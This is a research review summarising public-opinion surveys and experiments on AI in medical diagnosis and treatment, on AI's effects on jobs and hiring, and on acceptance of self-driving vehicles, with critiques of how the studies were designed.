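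Each person read about a municipal hospital that used AI to relieve its doctors, once for diagnosis and once for planning treatment. The scenarios varied in four ways:

- Autonomy: the AI either worked with doctors, who made the decisions, or decided by itself and told the patients.
- Cost: over ten years, the cost of diagnosis or treatment would halve, stay about the same or double.
- Reliability: the AI made wrong decisions more often than doctors, just as often or less often.
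- Transparency: doctors could trace the AI's decisions and monitored it constantly, could do so only in part and monitored it from time to time, or could not trace its decisions and did not monitor it.

There were 54 possible scenarios (2 × 3 × 3 × 3), and about 56 people saw each one. After each scenario, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they supported this use of AI, how risky they thought it was and how likely they thought they were to receive care tailored to them.

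Participants read randomly assigned versions, so the researchers could estimate how much each detail changed the ratings. The table shows the effects on support for AI in diagnosis, with the signs reversed from the original so that a positive number means more support.

| Detail in the scenario | Compared with | Change in support (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides by itself | AI works with doctors | −0.41 |
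| Costs double | Costs stay the same | −0.47 |
| Costs halve | Costs stay the same | −0.07 (not statistically significant) |
| More errors than doctors | As many errors as doctors | −0.78 |
| Fewer errors than doctors | As many errors as doctors | +0.70 |
| Partly traceable, monitored at times | Traceable, constantly monitored | −0.18 |
| Not traceable, not monitored | Traceable, constantly monitored | −0.86 |

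These effects can be added together to compare AIs that differ in more than one feature. Support for an AI that decides by itself but makes fewer errors than doctors is 0.29 points higher (0.70 − 0.41) than support for one that works with doctors and makes as many errors as they do. But if doctors can't trace or monitor the independent AI, support for it is 0.57 points lower than for the one that works with doctors. These sums assume, as the researchers' model does, that each feature has the same effect whatever the others are.

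Reliability had the most influence overall, explaining up to 10.5% of the variation in answers, compared with 4.0% for transparency, 1.5% for cost and 1.3% for autonomy. Together the four features explained less than 17%, so most of the variation came from something else, such as the views people already held.

This seems to conflict with Kuppanda's finding that human involvement is the factor studies report most often. One reason is that the experiment split human involvement between two features, since "transparency" included monitoring by doctors. Another is that a third of the scenarios described an AI that made more mistakes than doctors. A hospital would have little reason to buy such an AI, and including it makes reliability look more important.

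An earlier Danish experiment with about 1,000 people, which Kühne and colleagues discuss, found a different order of importance. Participants chose between hypothetical hospitals whose AI systems differed in six ways, including accuracy. The most important feature was whether doctors had ultimate responsibility for diagnosis and treatment, followed by whether anyone could explain the system's decisions and whether anyone had tested it for discrimination. A hospital could hold a doctor responsible for a decision made by an AI system, so the two experiments are compatible if people mainly want someone to check the AI and answer for its mistakes, and care less about whether a doctor makes each decision.

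In the German experiment, ratings averaged 4.3 for diagnosis and 4.4 for treatment on the original scale, where 7 means complete rejection, so they were slightly negative. These averages include all the scenarios with error-prone or unmonitored systems, so they don't measure how Germans view existing medical AI. The researchers also didn't weight the answers to match the population, because they were studying the effects of the features.

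In the German survey, people who considered their health worse than average were less critical than others of AI that decided by itself or cost more. The hospital patients surveyed by Busch and colleagues showed the reverse pattern. The two groups of ill people were probably quite different, though, since about a fifth of the German respondents rated their health worse than average, whereas only 1.5% of the patients reported very poor health. Neither study is good enough evidence that illness itself turns people for or against medical AI.

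### Useful, but not trusted to decide

*Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (Maclean, Aniq and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-question survey of 162 outpatients who came for scans at a London hospital network between September 2023 and January 2024. Of these, 78% thought AI would be useful in health care, 68% thought it would shorten waiting times and 53% thought it would be safe. But 50% would not trust a computer to make medical decisions, while 23% would, and 71% wanted doctors to be responsible for decisions in which they used AI.

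People can, without contradiction, expect a tool to be useful and not want it to make decisions. Expecting more mistakes does not fully explain the distrust, since 36% of people thought AI would make fewer errors than doctors and 29% thought it would make more. In a factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together, people who distrusted a computer's decisions tended to doubt that AI was useful and safe, and also to place more weight on personal treatment. A more accurate system would address the doubts about usefulness and safety, but not the preference for personal treatment.

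The wording of the questions probably exaggerated some of the results. For example, 93% agreed that it was important "to be treated as a person and not a number", but almost anyone would agree with that. The question about medical decisions mentioned "a computer", whereas those about usefulness and safety mentioned "artificial intelligence", and this difference alone may have reduced trust. The survey also used a convenience sample of only 162 people, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

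Maclean and colleagues based their London questionnaire on an earlier Dutch one, whose respondents had been more negative about trust and accountability. They point out that the difference could be due to the country or to the gap of about four years between the surveys. Repeating the London survey would help to settle this, and they designed the questionnaire to be reused.

### From X-rays to mental health

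People's willingness to involve AI also depends on the medical task. Busch and colleagues found that 67.9% of the hospital patients they surveyed were positive about certified AI software as a second opinion for doctors, 59.3% about software that analyses X-rays and 54.6% about software that diagnoses cancer. The gap was much wider in an American survey they cite, where 55% accepted AI for diagnoses from chest X-rays and 31% for cancer diagnoses. That survey was about AI replacing doctors, which probably made the seriousness of the disease matter more.

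When Busch and colleagues asked patients directly about severity, 11.4% would not accept AI for any illness, 27.9% would accept it only for minor illnesses such as a cold, 26.7% also for moderately severe ones such as appendicitis, and 34.0% also for severe ones such as cancer. However, in an experiment with 2,675 people, Robertson and colleagues found no significant effect of disease severity on whether participants chose AI.

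People appear to trust AI least in surgery, according to the literature summary in *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), the plan for a Romanian experiment on facial surgery. Beets and colleagues report that in 2016 only 8% of Americans were comfortable with AI deciding on their end-of-life care. Trust appears highest for tasks that hardly involve the relationship with a doctor. In a survey of 600 US adults cited by Hou and colleagues, 84.2% preferred AI for jobs such as scheduling appointments.

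By contrast, Kühne and colleagues found almost no difference between attitudes to AI in diagnosis and in treatment. Their scenarios stated how often the AI made mistakes and whether doctors monitored it. Without this information, people answering an ordinary survey may assume that AI reads X-rays well under supervision but would perform surgery badly and unsupervised. If so, some of the apparent differences between tasks come from these assumptions.

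Mental health shows the same variation within a single field. Benda, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, surveyed 500 US adults in September 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The sample matched the population by age, race and gender. About half (49.3%) expected AI to improve mental health care within five years. The researchers then asked how comfortable people would be with AI doing particular tasks instead of a professional:

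| Task for AI | Very or somewhat comfortable (%) |
|---|---|
| Recommending general ways to stay well | 71.4 |
| Recommending talk therapy | 65.6 |
| Telling someone that they have clinical depression | 24.6 |
| Telling someone that they have bipolar disorder | 20.6 |

People may be less comfortable with AI diagnosing bipolar disorder than suggesting more exercise because a mistaken diagnosis could change someone's life, while a mistaken suggestion to exercise does little harm. They may also feel that bad news should come from a human, even when it is correct. The survey can't separate these two reasons. Recommending medication was also among the less popular tasks, even though a doctor could disagree with the recommendation.

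Of the respondents, 77.8% were comfortable sharing mental health information with a human professional, 60% with an AI program that treats disease and 47.6% with an AI chatbot. The lower figure for chatbots fits the Ada Lovelace Institute's British survey from late 2024, in which concern about mental health chatbots outweighed the perceived benefit.

In Benda and colleagues' survey, 81.6% of respondents would hold the health professional responsible if AI led to a wrong diagnosis. This is another sign that patients expect doctors to check AI's results. Doctors may find it unfair to be held responsible when they can't see how the system reached its conclusion.

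### Two conflicting results on trust in diagnoses

In an American study that appears to contradict the general preference for doctors, surveyed visitors to the Minnesota State Fair trusted diagnoses by AI and by physicians almost equally (Stai, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Medicine*). By contrast, participants in three online experiments trusted AI less than human doctors (Juravle and colleagues, 2020, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Medical Diagnoses*).

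The samples are part of the explanation. Of the 264 people at the fair, 69% had at least a bachelor's degree and 88% were white. Beets and colleagues found that Americans with more education are more likely to expect AI to improve health. People who stop at a fair to answer questions about medical robots may also be more interested in technology than most. Juravle and colleagues' online participants were not a representative sample, so neither study can provide a national figure for trust.

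How the researchers set up the comparison probably matters more. Stai and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to a questionnaire with a diagnosis by either a physician or an AI application, so each person rated only one diagnosis. In Juravle and colleagues' first experiment, people read about a disease and then received two diagnoses in turn. In some groups, one came from a doctor and the other from AI, which drew attention to the difference. People may be satisfied with an AI diagnosis unless they can compare it with a doctor's.

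The questionnaire at the fair may also have influenced people's answers. Those who read the version with the AI diagnosis were significantly more likely to trust AI over a doctor to diagnose cancer. Learning that AI could make diagnoses may have made it seem more capable. Most of these visitors already overestimated the technology, wrongly believing that partially autonomous surgery was taking place.

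In their third experiment, Juravle and colleagues found that telling people AI performs better than doctors did not increase their trust in an AI diagnosis. Letting people choose between AI and a human doctor, while nudging them towards AI, removed the gap in trust between the two. Having some control over the choice may therefore matter more than information about accuracy.

Other evidence on the effect of information is mixed. Healthcare in Europe, a trade publication, describes an American study in which most patients weren't convinced that diagnoses by AI were as trustworthy as those by humans. The study's lead researcher thought that nudges, a doctor who listens and information about accuracy might increase acceptance. In the German experiment, support rose clearly when the scenario described an AI that made fewer errors than doctors. But the scenario was imaginary, so respondents had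 no reason to dispute the error rate. People who hear that a real system makes fewer errors than their doctor may not believe it, or may think their own case is unusual.

Research by Longoni and Bonezzi suggests that some people would stay with a doctor even if they believed an AI diagnosis. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* reports that 26% of their participants signed up for a diagnosis by AI, compared with 40% for one by a health care provider, and that most preferred a human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. Signing up is also closer to real behaviour than rating one's trust. The state fair result is therefore best read as showing that people can find an AI diagnosis credible, not that they have no preference between AI and a doctor.

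Medical AI has become more accurate since most of these surveys were conducted. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. In October 2026, Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its system had correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials.

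The Swedish trial tested AI as the radiologist's assistant, the arrangement most patients already want. The Microsoft result is harder to reconcile with that preference, because the AI did much better than the doctors when working alone. The survey of hospital patients was about who should have the final say when AI and doctors are equally accurate, but for some kinds of diagnosis the more relevant question may soon be how many extra mistakes people would accept to keep a doctor in charge.

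## Jobs and the workplace

Surveys about AI at work cover job losses across the economy, the threat to respondents' own jobs, and whether people accept AI hiring, assessing or managing them. Most people in the United States and Britain expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, but only a minority of workers fear losing their own. People's objections to AI in hiring are more about who should judge a person than about unemployment.

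News reports sometimes confuse these questions. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that 70% of about 2,200 registered US voters surveyed in June 2026 were concerned about AI taking jobs. The article describes this as concern about AI replacing "their jobs", but its chart is titled "AI Replacing Workers". If the voters were thinking of workers in general, 70% is in line with other polls, but if they were thinking of their own jobs, it is far higher than surveys of workers find, even though many registered voters are retired.

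### Jobs across the economy

In the 2026 round of a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives 73% for 2025 and 75% before that, so part of the rise reversed an earlier dip. Views changed most among adults under 30. In a year, the share of this group expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Pew Research Center found a lower overall figure of 71% in June 2026, even though it asked about the next 20 years, so people probably aren't making careful forecasts for a particular date.

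In a poll of 2,140 US adults from late September 2026, eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority in its approach to AI, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Respondents also rated other goals, such as promoting innovation, but didn't have to choose between them, so the poll doesn't show how much innovation they would give up to save jobs.

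The most detailed recent study is British. For the Policy Institute at King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a polling company surveyed 2,000 members of the UK public in April 2026, including 1,215 workers. It also surveyed 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses, whom the study calls employers. Each group chose between two forecasts:

| Group | AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates (%) | AI will create as many jobs as it eliminates, or more (%) | Don't know (%) |
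|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 57 | 17 | 26 |
| Workers | 54 | 21 | 25 |
| University students | 55 | 33 | 12 |
| Employers | 37 | 49 | 14 |

The pessimistic option added that the losses would lead to "widespread unemployment". Someone who expected a modest net loss had no suitable answer, and may have picked this one because it was closer. The same survey included a milder statement, that AI would create new jobs and opportunities to make up for those lost. 48% of the public disagreed and 28% agreed. In an American survey from January 2026 with the same statement, 53% disagreed and 35% agreed. So about half of the public in both countries seems to expect a net loss of jobs, but not all of them necessarily expect mass unemployment.

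Researchers in Britain and Canada also asked about a specific forecast. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. (He has since suggested that the nature of jobs will change to adapt.) In the British survey, 56% of the public thought this was likely. In a survey of 2,519 Canadian workers from September 2025, 16% thought it very likely, 48% somewhat likely and 36% unlikely, according to Schieman and Wilson, in *Will AI automation really kill jobs?*

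The answer options probably explain why the Canadians look more pessimistic. Their answers add up to 100% without any "don't know", which 18% of British workers chose. Among British workers who gave an opinion, about 70% thought the forecast was likely. The Canadian question also included a rise in unemployment to between 10% and 20%, which should have made agreement less common because both parts would have to come true. Most of the Canadians who agreed chose only "somewhat likely", which may not reflect a real expectation.

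Schieman and Wilson then asked the Canadian workers to explain their answers. Many of the pessimists talked more about employers' motives than about what AI can do. A 63-year-old writer said companies are greedy and want to get rid of as many jobs as possible, and a clinical manager expected firms to keep looking for savings. The optimists, a significant minority, mostly thought people would adapt to AI as they did to earlier technologies such as the internet.

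Distrust of companies seems to be common in Britain too. Among the public, 65% expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected society to share them fairly. Most (59%) thought companies would spend the savings from AI on more AI, leading to further job losses, while 15% thought they would hire people in new roles. Even among employers, 51% expected the money to go into more AI. Many people who expect job losses thus seem to be judging partly how companies will behave, and evidence about the technology alone is unlikely to change that judgement.

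### People's own jobs

Workers are less worried about their own jobs. In the British survey, 38% of workers were worried about AI replacing their own job, including 16% who were very worried, and 55% were not worried. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven percentage points more than a year earlier. Gallup, which ran the survey, had found 15% in 2021 and 22% in 2023, according to The Star's *Fear of being made obsolete grips college-educated US workers* (2023). The seven-point increase implies a share of about 20% in 2025, so the rise since 2021 has not been steady.

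Gallup also asks workers how likely their job is to disappear within five years because of new technology, automation or AI. In early 2026, about 19% thought this was somewhat or very likely, according to Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*. Only 3% to 4% have chosen "very likely" in most rounds since 2023.

An earlier study gives a much higher figure. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 people in the US labour force to estimate the chance that they would lose their job or not find one within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%, and almost 40% of people answered above 50%.

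| Survey | Question about the worker's own job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golin and Rauh, published January 2023 | Chance of losing the job, or not finding one, within ten years | Average of 35% |
| Makridis, early 2026 | Will the job disappear within five years? | 19% somewhat or very likely |
| The Policy Institute at King's College London, April 2026 | Worried about AI replacing the job? | 38% worried |
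| Saad, published September 2026 | Worried that technology could make the job obsolete? | 27% worried |

Fear has probably not fallen since Golin and Rauh's study, even though its figure is higher. That figure is an average probability rather than a share of workers, and everyone could give a 35% chance without anyone thinking job loss was likely. Golin and Rauh also asked about a period twice as long, included unemployed people and counted failure to find work. People who have no idea often answer 50% to such questions, which would raise the average. The study is still useful for comparing groups. Workers in education, social services and protective services gave an average below 25%, while those in food preparation and transport gave nearly 50%.

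Job worries may be shifting from less educated workers to graduates. In Golin and Rauh's study, less educated workers thought they were at greater risk. But Gallup found that the increase in worry between 2021 and 2023 was almost entirely among graduates, and in the British survey of 2026, graduate workers were more worried about their own job (45%) than other workers (34%). A likely reason is that generative AI can do writing and coding, which make up a large part of many graduates' work, while earlier worries about automation were largely about manual tasks. The Center Square's poll did find more concern among less educated voters, but its wording was unclear, so it is weak evidence about people's own jobs.

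Using AI doesn't seem to reassure workers. Makridis found that frequent users were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear losing their jobs within five years. Workers whose tasks generative AI can do well were also more fearful. Sanders (2026) reported that frequent use of AI at work and alarm about job loss had both increased in a Gallup poll from February 2026. Many of those who didn't use AI gave reasons other than fear for their jobs, such as a preference for working without it, ethical objections or worries about data privacy.

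According to Makridis, good management weakens the link between frequent AI use and fear. The link was 6.8 percentage points smaller among workers who felt most respected than among others, and 11.1 points smaller among those who felt most strongly that their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Gallup surveyed the same people repeatedly, so differences in personality or type of job can't easily explain this result, but changes at the company could. For example, a firm planning redundancies might push its staff to use AI and treat them worse at the same time, and the staff would have good reason to be afraid.

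Fear of losing a job to AI can also change people's politics. Golin and Rauh told some randomly chosen respondents how much risk other people in their occupation saw. Those who learned of a higher risk than they had expected became more supportive of taxes and government payments, and more likely to say they would join a union. When the risk was at least 50 percentage points higher than they had expected, the average income tax rate they favoured rose by four points. They didn't become more willing to retrain or change occupation. The risk figures were workers' own estimates, so the experiment shows how believing in a risk affects people, not whether the risk is real.

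### Why people expect job losses but feel safe

Workers can consistently worry about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI without worrying about their own jobs. If AI eliminated one job in five and nothing replaced them, the economy would be in serious trouble, but four in five workers would still have their jobs. In the British survey, 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact and 55% were not worried about their own job, so at least 24% held both views, and many of them could turn out to be right.

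People also know more about their own work than about other people's. In Britain, 48% of workers thought AI could do very little or none of their day-to-day work as well as they could. Asked about particular occupations, 46% of the public thought AI would replace computer programmers or reduce their number, and 44% said the same of graphic designers, but only 8% said so of builders. A builder could therefore expect many office jobs to be lost and still reasonably feel that their own was safe. Graduates were more likely than other workers to think AI could do at least some of their work to their standard (49% against 33%), and they were more worried, which suggests that workers' fears depend partly on what they think AI can do.

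The British public guessed that 35% of UK workers were in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, while the International Monetary Fund's estimate is about 70%. The higher figure suggests that many people who think AI has little to do with their work are wrong. It doesn't mean that 70% of workers are at risk, because it includes jobs in which AI would only help.

Some of the gap probably comes from a tendency to think that problems happen to other people. The British researchers tested this on a different subject by asking a random half of their public sample about "people's ability to think for themselves" and the other half about their own. In the first group, 60% thought AI tools were making people worse at it, but only 27% of the second group thought AI tools were making them worse at it themselves. The second group could also answer "I don't use AI tools", and 18% did.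 Excluding them raises the 27% to 33%, so most of the difference remains. Many people must think they use AI more sensibly than others do, and they may think something similar about their value to an employer.

Employers show a similar gap. In the same survey, 59% of them thought AI was likely to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but only 26% expected it to replace more than a quarter of the entry-level roles in their own organisation within three years. These answers cover different periods and types of job, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but it is hard to see where such large losses would come from if most employers are right about their own firms. Among employers already using AI, 22% said they had made people redundant or reduced hiring because of it.

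Age is another possible reason, since older workers may expect to retire before AI can do their job. In Britain, 44% of workers aged 16 to 29 thought they would probably need to retrain for another career because of AI during their lifetime, compared with 16% of those aged 45 to 64. Golin and Rauh found a similar difference among the top tenth of earners: those under 40 put their chance of losing their job within ten years at nearly 50%, while older ones put it below 30%.

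### Effects on working life

Surveys about job losses don't cover how AI affects the jobs that remain. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a January 2024 survey of more than 9,000 workers in Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. When asked how new technologies such as robots and AI affected their work, more workers reported positive than negative effects on their safety and comfort, pay, and control over what they do and when.

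Answers on job security varied more. Workers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain were the most positive about automation's effect on their pay and job security. Workers in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States were neutral or negative, and Americans were the most pessimistic overall. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the four more positive countries have strong social safety nets. This explanation is reasonable, since losing a job costs a worker less where the state provides more support, but nine countries are too few to separate the effect of safety nets from that of other national differences.

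People with more education sometimes had more negative views of AI, although economists have often expected technology to benefit educated workers most. Workers whose jobs involved solving complex problems were more positive, as were those who felt that their employer valued them. Education and complex work often go together, so this difference may mean that people's daily work affects their view of a new tool more than their qualifications do.

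Armstrong and colleagues also tested two ways of winning workers over. All the workers read about an imaginary technology called Alpha. One group learned only that their employer would give it to them, another that they could help decide how to use it, and a third that they would get a bonus if it made them more productive. The bonus improved workers' expectations, but the chance to give input had no significant effect. This fits the complaints about who benefits from AI. The result doesn't rule out that workers want a say, because a promise of consultation in a made-up scenario is easier to dismiss than a concrete bonus.

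Amazon, which uses many robots in its warehouses, sponsored the survey, though the researchers say they designed and conducted it independently. The results cover robots and other automation as well as AI, and they are almost three years old. Perceived benefits for pay or safety don't refute forecasts of job losses, because a worker may welcome a machine that does the heavy lifting and still expect the company to need fewer people.

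Workers were less enthusiastic in the British survey, which is more recent, though its questions were different. In April 2026, 35% of workers were excited about AI making their job easier or more interesting, and 55% were not. Of the workers who used AI, 33% said it made them better at their job, 11% said worse and 47% said it made no difference. By contrast, 86% of employers using AI reported improvements in productivity. Both groups may be right, because a firm can save time and money without its staff feeling any better at their jobs. Graduates were more excited than other workers about AI's effect on their jobs (41% against 28%), but also more worried about losing them.

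### AI in hiring and management

Many Americans objected to automated hiring before ChatGPT was released. In *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), Pew found that 57% of Americans thought it was unacceptable for a computer program to screen job applicants' résumés, and 67% objected to software that analyses videos of job interviews. A program can check a résumé for qualifications against a list, but most people would expect rating a person's manner on video to need human judgement.

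An experiment by Min Kyung Lee (2018), *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, helps to explain this difference. Lee asked people online to read about decisions at work and varied whether a human manager or an algorithm made them. Two kinds of decision, assigning and scheduling work, needed what Lee called mechanical skills, such as processing data. The other two, hiring people and evaluating their work, needed human skills, such as intuition and judging character. Participants rated how fair the decision was, how much they trusted it and how it would make them feel.

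For the mechanical tasks, people found the algorithm's decisions as fair and trustworthy as the manager's. They attributed this to the algorithm's efficiency and objectivity, and to the manager's authority. For hiring and evaluation, they found the algorithm less fair and less trustworthy, and felt more negatively about its decisions. Participants thought it lacked intuition and couldn't make subjective judgements, and some found it dehumanising to have a machine evaluate them. They also valued the recognition that comes with a human manager's approval, which an algorithm can't easily provide.

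The experiment measured people's beliefs, not how well algorithms perform. A more accurate hiring system might overcome the objection that machines can't judge people, but not the feeling that they shouldn't. The scenarios were also imaginary, so participants had no pay or promotion at stake. In 2018 few people had talked to software that could hold a convincing conversation, so the belief that algorithms lack intuition could have weakened since then.

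Later surveys suggest the objection has lasted. In December 2022, Pew found that 71% of Americans opposed AI making the final decision on whom to hire, and 7% were in favour. Opinion was more divided on AI reviewing applications, with 41% opposed and 28% in favour. Two thirds said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to help with hiring decisions, though people who need work may apply anyway.

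In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. The share who thought it was worse fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but hardly changed for hiring recommendations. Chatbots improved greatly over those years, so if people mainly doubted AI's competence at hiring, some of that doubt should have faded too. It may have persisted because rejected applicants rarely learn what the software did, whereas people can try out a chatbot's medical advice themselves.

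The newest British figures cover AI's perceived effects on quality and don't directly measure acceptance. In April 2026, 35% of the public thought AI tools were making the management of people at work worse, and 17% thought they were making it better. For job and university applications, 34% said worse and 21% said better. Only 25% agreed that AI would lead to more diversity and inclusion in the workforce, while 45% disagreed. Among employers, 54% agreed, and 31% already used AI in human resources or recruitment.

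Distrust of the companies using AI probably adds to these doubts. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, who are more likely to be applying for a first job, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

### How researchers measure employees' attitudes

Much of the academic research on AI at work uses long employee questionnaires instead of single poll questions. Bagočiūnaitė and Endriulaitienė (2026) systematically reviewed this research in *Understanding Employee Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*. They searched two databases in June 2025, found 642 records and kept 29 studies, published between 2021 and 2025. They examined how researchers define and measure employees' attitudes to AI, so they didn't calculate how favourable those attitudes are.

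Few of the 29 studies clearly defined "attitude". Four treated it as positive or negative feelings towards AI. One divided it into thoughts, emotions and behaviour, and another into positive, negative and "instrumental" attitudes, the last meaning a practical reason to keep using AI. Park and colleagues defined attitude as a tendency to evaluate something with some degree of favour or disfavour. They left out the intention to use AI because they saw it as a result of attitude. Most of the other studies did not explicitly define attitude and measured related things, such as how useful AI seemed, how easy it was to use or how much employees trusted it.

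There is no standard questionnaire either. Some questionnaires had three or four questions about AI, while the longest had 49, and researchers often adapted questions from studies of other technologies. Bagočiūnaitė and Endriulaitienė conclude that these differences make the results hard to compare.

Results can depend on which questionnaire a study uses. An accountant who finds AI very useful but expects it to replace her within three years would appear favourable on a scale of usefulness and unfavourable on a scale of anxiety. If a study includes job insecurity in its measure of attitude, it cannot test whether fear of job loss causes negative attitudes, because the supposed cause is part of the effect. A study that measures intentions may not distinguish between wanting to use AI and using it because an employer requires it.

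Eight of the 29 studies were about managers or executives, five about human resources staff and ten about employees in general. Managers and recruiters usually decide whether to use AI on other people, so their willingness to adopt it is weak evidence of whether an applicant would accept a rejection from it. Most of the studies also surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether employees warm to AI as they get used to it or have become more afraid, as Gallup's repeated surveys suggest they have.

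## Self-driving vehicles

Most Americans would be uncomfortable riding in a car that drives itself, and most think a car with a human driver is safer. But Waymo, an Alphabet company, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and crash records suggest they are safer than cars with human drivers. Much of the academic research on acceptance was done before people could easily hail such a taxi, so it measured reactions to something hardly anyone had tried.

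Researchers use the terms autonomous, automated, driverless and self-driving, but don't always mean the same kind of vehicle. Engineers distinguish levels of automation. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but needs a person ready to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi (robotaxi), needs no driver within a certain area, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere.

### Expected benefits and feared risks

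*Recent Trends in the Public Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists the usual hoped-for benefits, including fewer accidents, mobility for people who can't drive, lower emissions, less congestion and free time for people who would otherwise be driving. In *Fear of AI*, Cugurullo and Acheampong (2023) found that most of the 1,233 people they surveyed in Dublin in 2018 expected self-driving cars to take away the stress of driving, ease congestion and save lives.

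Americans seemed less hopeful about safety in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 adult citizens from May 2026. Respondents could pick any number of advantages and disadvantages of a driverless taxi compared with one that has a human driver:

| Advantage | % | Disadvantage | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tipping | 45 | Technical malfunctions | 59 |
| Available at all hours | 40 | Job losses for drivers | 59 |
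| No social interaction | 34 | Trouble with unexpected situations | 53 |
| Less risk of harm from a driver | 29 | No human assistance | 49 |
| More privacy | 26 | Confusion over liability after accidents | 40 |
| Less human error | 25 | Limited ability to change the route | 36 |
| Less discrimination | 25 | No social interaction | 27 |
| Lower cost | 20 | Less privacy | 15 |
| Fewer accidents | 17 | Overly cautious driving | 13 |
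| Shorter journeys | 7 | Longer journeys | 10 |

The most popular advantages have little to do with how well the car drives. A quarter of respondents expected less human error but only 17% expected fewer accidents, so some presumably think the software will make its own mistakes.

Hacking, which was not on YouGov's list, was one of the three main fears in Dublin, along with system failure and collisions with cyclists, pedestrians and other cars. Roughly three in ten people were very worried about each danger in the questionnaire. Liability is a common concern in Europe and North America because it is unclear how courts would divide the blame for a crash between the manufacturer, the software developer and the user.

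The worry about unexpected situations has some basis. *Denverites aren't ready to let Waymo take the wheel* (Axios, 2026) describes a Waymo that spent about an hour trying to get past roadworks in Denver that August, making U-turns before it stopped in a traffic lane. But such difficulty doesn't necessarily make the cars dangerous. The article cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities. Waymo's own research, covering 220 million driverless miles, found 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

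Few Americans believe that driverless cars are this safe. In the May 2026 poll, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, and 7% thought a driverless car was. When asked to compare a driverless car with their own driving, 72% chose themselves and 8% chose the driverless car. Some respondents may have been thinking of other companies' cars, which the Waymo figures don't cover, and some are better drivers than average, but neither point seems enough to explain such a lopsided result. Kenesei et al. (2025) argue that acceptance depends on the risks people perceive, not necessarily the real ones, so better crash statistics may do little to raise it if people don't hear of them or don't believe them.

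### The technology acceptance model

Most academic studies of attitudes to self-driving vehicles use some version of the technology acceptance model, which Davis and colleagues developed in the 1980s to explain why people take up new computer systems. Its two main factors are perceived usefulness, which is the benefit a person expects from using a technology, and perceived ease of use, which is how little effort they think it will take. Both predict the intention to use it. Ease of use also has an indirect effect, since people tend to find a technology less useful if it is hard to operate.

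Researchers measure each ingredient by asking how far people agree with several statements, such as that a self-driving car would make their journeys more productive. They average the answers into scores and estimate an equation like this one:

intention = a + b₁ × usefulness + b₂ × ease of use

Here a is a constant, and b₁ is the difference in intention between two people who are one point apart on usefulness but equal on ease of use. Similarly, b₂ is the difference between two people who are one point apart on ease of use but equal on usefulness. If b₁ is much larger than b₂, usefulness is the better predictor.

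The model fits a spreadsheet program better than a robotaxi, because a robotaxi passenger has almost nothing to operate but could die if the vehicle fails. Researchers have therefore added trust and perceived risk to the model. Many also borrow from the related theory of planned behaviour, which includes social norms (whether people who matter to you would approve) and perceived behavioural control (whether you feel able to carry out the behaviour).

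### What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis can pool correlations as well as differences between averages. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Suppose one study of 1,000 people finds a correlation of 0.6 between trust and intention, and another of 500 people finds 0.3. Weighted by sample size, the pooled correlation is (1,000 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.3) / 1,500 = 0.5. Squaring it gives 0.25, which means that differences in trust would account for a quarter of the variation in intention. (Real meta-analyses use more elaborate weights.)

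Kaye, Somoray and colleagues (2021), in *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles*, reviewed research on whether people would accept privately used cars from Level 3 to Level 5 automation. They found 2,354 articles and kept 35. Perceived benefits, ease of use, social norms and perceived behavioural control all had positive pooled correlations with both attitudes to the cars and intentions to use them. People who trusted the cars and people who enjoy thrills were also more likely to intend to use them.

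People who knew more about self-driving cars were less inclined to use them. This is surprising because earlier surveys had linked awareness of the technology to more positive views. However, people can be aware of self-driving cars without knowing much about them, and those who are well informed may know more about the cars' failures. A 2021 literature review by Othman, summarised by Biały and colleagues, found that fear grew with the number of reported accidents.

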